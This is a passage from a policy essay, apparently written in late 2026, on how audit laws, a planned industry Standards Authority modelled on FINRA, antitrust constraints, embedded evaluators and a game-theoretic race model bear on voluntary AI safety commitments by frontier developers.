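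The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They may not assess their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign to the audit anyone who worked there on the same subject in the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. But the law gives the audited company no legal benefit. The auditor has to send its report only to that company, so customers will learn the result only if the company tells them or another law requires it.

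The two laws may still prove useful later, because a legislature that wanted to require or reward audits would have qualified auditors to turn to. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, but Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards future audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

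The EPA kept its rewards and made entry harder, while California dropped its reward. Both outcomes fit Coglianese and Nash's prediction that politics will not allow a government to give large benefits without demanding much in return. Two industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the California bill even when it still offered near-total immunity. Their complaints included vague terms, such as "heightened care", and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

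### When the law asks for the same thing

A government can reward members of a voluntary program by relaxing mandatory rules for them, as the EU code illustrates. But mandatory rules also raise what every firm must do, so membership distinguishes a firm only by what it does beyond legal requirements.

The Seoul commitments have already lost some of their value in this way. California's law on safety frameworks, which the governor approved in September 2025, binds large developers whether or not they signed in Seoul. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. For a company covered by these laws, signing in Seoul still adds mainly the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable level. California's law lets each developer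 decide what level is acceptable.

Illinois could do the same to the White House accord. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which legislators had passed by the end of May 2026 and Governor Pritzker had signalled he would sign. The bill would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year to assess their internal controls and describe any serious departures from the law. State officials could read the full report, and the company would have to publish a summary, neither of which the accord requires. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require a check by a licensed auditor twice a year. If either requirement takes effect, a company will get no credit for promising at the White House to appoint an auditor.

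Turning a club's voluntary commitments into law is bad for the club but usually good for the public. A law binds the companies that refused to sign, and a member can't escape it by resigning. But companies that used to do more than the minimum may stop if nobody notices the difference. California's legislators considered a way to keep the difference visible in SB 813. As of June 2026, the bill provided for two standards, one for meeting the law and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceeded it. Developers that met the advanced standard would have had a credential that others lacked. The final version contains neither standard.

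Membership would still have some benefits under all these laws. A duty to report an incident to a government does not entitle OpenAI to hear about a jailbreak that Google has found, so the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings would still be valuable. Clubs could also write the standards that auditors need. Illinois's bill would require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but four trade associations told California's legislators that the AI auditing business was "virtually non-existent" and lacked comprehensive standards.

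On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). On the same day it released the recommendations of a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. Several of these duties cover what companies promised in Seoul. A new regulator would enforce all six with "significant penalties". But the government didn't provide a draft law, a start date, or a definition of which companies are covered, so the announcement doesn't yet reduce the value of any voluntary program.

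### Would valuable rewards weaken the standards?

One objection to legal rewards is that companies will spend money to make them easier to obtain. The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee expected private certifiers to start a "race to the bottom", because certifiers competing for clients benefit from being lenient. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, also hoped to become a certifier.

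The EPA's experience suggests the opposite. The pressure on Performance Track came mostly from environmental groups, members of Congress and the Inspector General, who wanted stricter entry requirements and smaller benefits. This is only partly reassuring. Few companies would hire a lobbyist to protect a benefit worth $1,350 a year, but immunity for AI accidents could be worth a great deal. The Inspector General could also compare members with other plants in their sector on compliance and toxic releases. AI developers have no common measure of safety, so an outsider would struggle to prove that a certified company was worse than average. The EPA also chose members itself and did not need to win clients.

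Immunity would also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing harm for which the courts would make it pay $10 billion. Immunity would then be worth $100 million a year, or $1 billion in total if the developer values each year's money at nine tenths of the previous year's. That might persuade it to accept a costly delay to a model, which no other benefit of membership seems able to do. But the same expected damages give the developer a financial reason to prevent the harm. Halving the risk would save it $50 million a year without immunity, but nothing with it. The certifier's rules would have to replace all the care that the fear of damages had produced, including precautions that nobody had thought to write into a standard.

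A smaller reward avoids most of this danger but gives companies less reason to join. How auditors are paid also matters. SB 813 prohibits payments that depend on an audit's result, but developers may still choose and pay their auditors, so a lenient auditor can expect to be hired again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a proposal from Anthropic to fund evaluators through government grants or pooled funding, so that they do not depend on any one developer. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish their reviews, which would at least force a certifier that passed everybody to defend its reasoning in public.

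Australia is considering a narrower reward that depends less on membership. In October 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government expand "limited use" protections, which restrict how far enforcers can use a company's voluntary incident reports against it. The government has agreed to explore a similar protection, though its November announcement did not mention one. A company would earn this protection each time it reported an incident, so there would be no general standard of conduct for a club to weaken. But a company might report a serious failure mainly to keep the evidence from an enforcer, so the law would have to let the regulator establish the same facts in other ways.

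## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a self-regulatory body for their industry, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They were modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers and can put a brokerage out of business by expelling it. FINRA gets that power from federal law, but the three companies had tried and failed to involve the government in their plan.

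### What the companies had in mind

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the funding, since the body would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

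Most of the further detail originated in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three functions from the reports: setting standards for testing models before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. 李's fuller account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the authority would specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises.

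The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, and the draft never won enough support inside the administration. According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

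The working group had not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models (models that anyone can download), unless their models reached a capability threshold that the authority would set. Nobody had announced what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

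The candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's center. Both know the subject well, but METR might want the authority to certify it as an auditor, and Christiano would be advising on rules for a company he has ties to. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

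The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in October, but the better-sourced accounts don't support this, and there was no reliable sign of a launch by December.

### Why expulsion from FINRA hurts

With narrow exceptions, an American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm must stop trading for the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to court.

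FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, started as a voluntary club under a 1938 law. The law let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. These discounts were a valuable club good, because a firm that stayed out had trouble earning anything from new share issues. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory.

| | FINRA | The planned authority, as reported in September 2026 |
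|---|---|---|
| Who may join, and what must they do? | Firms that trade securities for the public must join and follow rules the SEC has approved | Undecided; the authority would set standards for testing and reporting |
| Who checks? | FINRA's own examiners | Certified auditors, and possibly the authority |
| What happens to a member that shirks? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Undecided |
| Who rewards membership? | The law, which closes the business to most non-members | Nobody yet |
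| Who oversees the body? | The SEC and the courts | Nobody in government |

Public oversight protects members as well as investors. Brokers compete, so a club of brokers might punish an unwelcome newcomer for breaking a rule that everyone breaks. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm might otherwise have closed before the government reviewed its case.

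Oversight also takes time, and the SEC can take months to approve a new FINRA rule. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". He still considered self-policing "no substitute for hard law". An AI authority could perhaps act quickly under oversight if a public agency approved its general rules and let it update the tests itself.

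### What an expelled developer would lose

A developer expelled from the planned authority could still train and sell models in the United States. It would lose its say in the standards and any certificate from the authority. Customers might notice, but the reputation of a company as famous as OpenAI depends on much more than one certificate. The expelled developer's former partners would also lose their say in how it tested its models.

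The authority could become much more powerful if customers insisted on its approval. A bank might buy only certified models, or an insurer might refuse to cover firms that use uncertified ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such customers bring a developer a profit of $1 billion a year and that it values each year's money at nine tenths of the previous year's. Expulsion would then cost it $10 billion. A developer sure to be caught breaking the rules would accept a delay costing several billion dollars to avoid that. Of the rewards in the earlier sections, only legal immunity seems able to achieve the same. But customers are unlikely to refuse the best model on the market because a body with no track record disapproves of it.

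A government could create the same pressure by law. Piper Alderman explains that Australia's planned protections will apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. If a country accepted the authority's certificate as proof that a company meets such rules, expulsion would threaten the company's business there. A large developer might still give up the Australian market rather than delay a model, but it could hardly give up the American one.

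### The antitrust problem

Unless a law authorizes it, competitors who agree to punish another competitor risk breaking antitrust law. A safety rule can be an excuse for removing a rival, and even a rule adopted in good faith may cause the rival to lose customers. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for office-supply shops, the Supreme Court held that a group may sometimes expel a member lawfully. But it said courts should presume the expulsion illegal if the group has market power or controls something a firm needs to compete.

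The authority can expel a developer with little legal risk while expulsion has little effect. Once banks and insurers insist on its certificate, expulsion becomes an effective punishment but also much easier to challenge in court. FINRA avoids most of this problem because Congress authorised its discipline and the SEC reviews it. But even a supervised body has to act fairly. In 1963 the New York Stock Exchange lost an antitrust case after it made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling him why.

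The authority could also exclude rivals through its choice of standards. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, for example, would bar open models, which their developers cannot recall. That rule might be sensible, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly from closed models, so their rivals would suspect a commercial motive. Cohere's chief executive, who had accused the leading companies of forming a cartel, wrote that he accepted the need for guardrails and that "the dispute is over who writes them". In 1988 the Supreme Court took a similar complaint seriously, refusing antitrust immunity to a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code.

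Chinese developers have the same complaint on a larger scale. China Daily described a related proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

Amodei had published that proposal on 12 September, in an essay that called on the industry to slow down together. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before beginning.

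Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that the companies had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

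Their evidence looks weak, since it consists largely of executives publicly agreeing with an essay. A court may well want stronger proof of an actual deal. But the authority would give future plaintiffs a written agreement to cite, which would be especially useful if the authority's testing rules delayed a popular model.

Amodei and Altman disagree less than they appear to. Altman is probably right about the steps a company can take alone, and Amodei is probably right about agreements to slow down. Altman had in mind steps such as inviting an outside evaluator or publishing test results, which a company can do without asking its competitors. Companies can also warn each other about a jailbreak at fairly low risk, as the Frontier Model Forum's exchange suggests. Competitors take a much greater risk if they agree on when to release their models or punish a company that releases too early.

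The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the regular meetings promised in the White House accord might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. That waiver would be weak, because the administration can decide not to sue but can't stop subscribers or rivals from suing, and private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can reliably protect the companies from such suits. Any exemption should probably be narrow. Van 't Veld and Kotchen saw a use for one where an industry club needs to limit its size, but a safety club with half a dozen possible members has little reason to turn anyone away.

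### Evaluators inside the companies

In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day and said its evaluators would have "employee-like access". This could improve monitoring more than anything in the earlier AI pledges. An outside tester given a finished model for a week can measure what it does, but someone working in the building can see whether the company skipped a test or ignored the results. At Peach Bottom, engineers from another company working in the control room reported the sleeping operators whom visiting inspectors had not caught.

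Those engineers could also go to a regulator when the managers did nothing, and an AI evaluator needs a similar option. In the example from the first section, the club had to catch two thirds of shirkers. Suppose an embedded evaluator notices 80% of broken promises, but only 30% of what she notices reaches anyone outside. The company then faces consequences for only 24% of its broken promises, so it still gains by shirking. If her contract required every serious finding to go to the authority, and the authority acted on it, the figure would be 80%.

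Evaluators with employee-like access may also share employees' worries about speaking up. In October, according to the Los Angeles Times, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". An evaluator whose access the company can end at any time has similar reasons to soften her criticism. She would be freer to speak if the authority hired her, paid her from a common fund and moved her to another developer every year or two, though the next developer would worry about what she had learned.

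The authority could also decide what auditors should test. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord does not set technical standards for this. If Anthropic and OpenAI each decided what their own auditors tested, outsiders could not compare the findings.

### A model of an AI race with voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when companies in a race would commit to safety precautions. In the model, two companies compete to complete $W$ development steps. In each round, a company either takes precautions at a cost of $c$ or skips them at no cost and works $s$ times as fast. The two share a market income of $b$ each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize, $B$, which they split if they finish together. A company that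 has skipped precautions throughout suffers a disaster with probability $p_r$ and loses everything it has earned.

In the paper's main example, $b=4$, $c=1$, $s=1.5$, $W=100$ and $B=10{,}000$. If the risk of disaster is 60%, each company earns the following average amount per round.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes precautions** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Company skips them** | 61 | 31 |

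Two careful companies each get half the prize over 100 rounds, or 50 a round, plus 1 from the market after costs. A careless company facing a careful one gets the whole prize in two thirds of the time, or 150 a round, plus 2.4 from the market, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping any of it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, so both skip them and each earns 31 instead of 51.

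The dilemma does not arise at every level of risk. When the prize is much larger than the market income, two careful companies each earn about $B/2W$ a round and two careless ones about $(1-p_r)sB/2W$. Precautions are therefore better for the pair when $p_r$ is above $1-1/s$. To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues compare how the two strategies do in total against one careful rival and one careless one. Carelessness then earns about $3s(1-p_r)B/2W$ and care still about $B/2W$, because a careful company wins nothing against a careless one. The companies therefore need help to act safely when

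$$1-\frac{1}{s} < p_r < 1-\frac{1}{3s},$$

which is between 33% and 78% in the example. Above that range, companies take precautions for their own sake. Below it, the model counts skipping precautions as the better choice for everyone.

Han and colleagues then let the two companies promise each other, before the race, to take precautions. The promise binds them only if both accept. A company can follow one of five strategies.

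| Strategy | Promises? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Takes precautions if the rival promises, skips them otherwise, and punishes a rival that cheats |
| Non-punisher | Yes | The same, but leaves the punishing to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always skips precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always skips precautions |
| Unconditionally safe company | No | Always takes precautions |

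With peer punishment, the wronged company slows down both the cheat and itself. In the examples, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful company. The punisher's speed falls by 0.3 in one case and by 1, to zero, in the other. With institutional punishment, an outside body such as the European Union slows the cheat without slowing the other company, so no punisher strategy is needed. Neither kind of punishment applies to a company that never promised anything.

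The model has 100 companies, which tend to copy whichever strategy earns more and occasionally try another at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails. Open risk-takers dominate when the risk is low, punishers in the lower part of the dilemma range, and unconditionally safe companies when the risk is high. This is the ideal result in the model. Without the option to promise, punishing every careless company works less well. If punishment is severe and barely reduces the punisher's own payoff, it stops risk-taking even where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Much risk-taking remains in the dilemma range when punishing others greatly reduces a company's own payoff.

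Institutional punishment gives a similar pattern, in which smaller penalties produce less safety in the dilemma range. Peer punishment also allows some cheaters to survive when it is a heavy burden on the punisher, and the paper suggests damaging the cheaters' public reputation as a remedy.

Promises work in the model because punishers take precautions only when their rival has also promised to, so a company that refuses to promise gains no advantage over them. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, a signatory promises to hold back a dangerous model whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's revised policy is closer to the punishers' strategy because it lets the company continue when a competitor is near, but no competitor made a matching promise to stop. A matching promise would also be close to what the antitrust plaintiffs object to. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could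 enforce such agreements, but American courts generally won't enforce a contract that illegally restrains competition.

The advice to leave honest risk-takers alone depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless company. At a 20% risk, two careless companies earn about 62 each per round, against 51 for two careful ones, so carelessness is the better outcome in the model. That advantage comes entirely from finishing sooner, since over the whole race a careless company earns about 4,100 and a careful one 5,100. If a disaster also did more than about 3,500 of harm to the public, roughly a third of the prize, the advantage would disappear. Frontier developers themselves warn of far greater harm, which would make the case for leaving a non-signatory free much weaker.

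The model also assumes that each company sees whether the other cheated and that somebody can slow the cheater down. The planned authority would need something like embedded evaluators to detect cheating, and it has no reported power to slow a company down. The model has two companies, but in a race between six, one could release the other five by refusing to promise if the agreement required everyone's consent. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results with more players but leave agreements among several companies to future work.

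Later research has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related race with more than two companies, in which each careless round adds to a company's own risk. It reports that leading AI models play this race in more extreme ways than people do, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that real companies will all settle on the same strategy. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) questions whether AI development has to be a race at all. Several AI systems might succeed side by side, and shared tests or a promise to share extraordinary profits could make winning less important. If so, a smaller penalty would be enough to keep companies to their commitments.

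### Too many overlapping pledges

The planned authority would operate alongside many existing pledges, which don't all cover the same subjects. The New Delhi commitments, which AI companies made at India's AI summit in February 2026, mainly concern statistics on how people use AI and tests of how well models work in different languages. But several other pledges overlap, and the next table compares, on one subject, those that apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

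| Promise or plan | What it asks for from outsiders |
|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Experts who help to test models |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Evaluations that the company considers "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges, September 2026 | Evaluators who work inside the company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | An auditor who assesses the company's controls |
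| The planned authority | Tests and auditors that meet a common standard |

A company that gave outside testers access to a model for a week could claim to have kept the promises of 2023 and 2024. It would not have kept the pledge to embed evaluators, and whether it had satisfied the accord would depend on what the testers examined. Few customers will work out how these commitments differ. They are more likely to hear that the company has signed five safety agreements and give it credit for each.

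In December 2026 the Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland that autumn, added ten more promises. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* reports that leading companies, including Nvidia, agreed to them, and that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, released the text. Under the principles, AI must serve human beings and the environment, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* adds that they require humans always to be in control, and lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose representatives attended the launch.

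The companies could hardly have disagreed with these principles, and there is no sign that the principles assign anyone to check whether the companies follow them. Keeping humans in control is a far more ambitious aim than publishing a safety framework, but anyone can see whether a framework exists.

Each new pledge also adds work for the few outsiders who check whether companies keep them. Wang and colleagues needed 480 judgements to assess the 2023 commitments, so seven pledges of that length would require 3,360. A watchdog with a small staff will check some pledges poorly or not at all, so a company is less likely to be caught breaking a promise than if it had made fewer.

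Overlap has some benefits. A government can use a meeting to win over companies that ignored the last one, and repeated promises may gradually become an expectation that nobody wants to defy. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach a global agreement on AI at the group's Manchester summit in November 2027. The Dumfries House meetings may have made that a little easier by getting American executives to accept the general aim.

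Deciding what the companies' existing promises require might therefore be among the authority's most useful functions, though it is the least noticed. The authority could publish one list of duties to replace the various wordings, and rule on disputed cases. In 2025, such a body could have settled whether Google's experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro counted as deployment. But Google would be one of the authority's founders, so critics would have little reason to accept the ruling unless the people who made it were independent of the companies that funded the authority.
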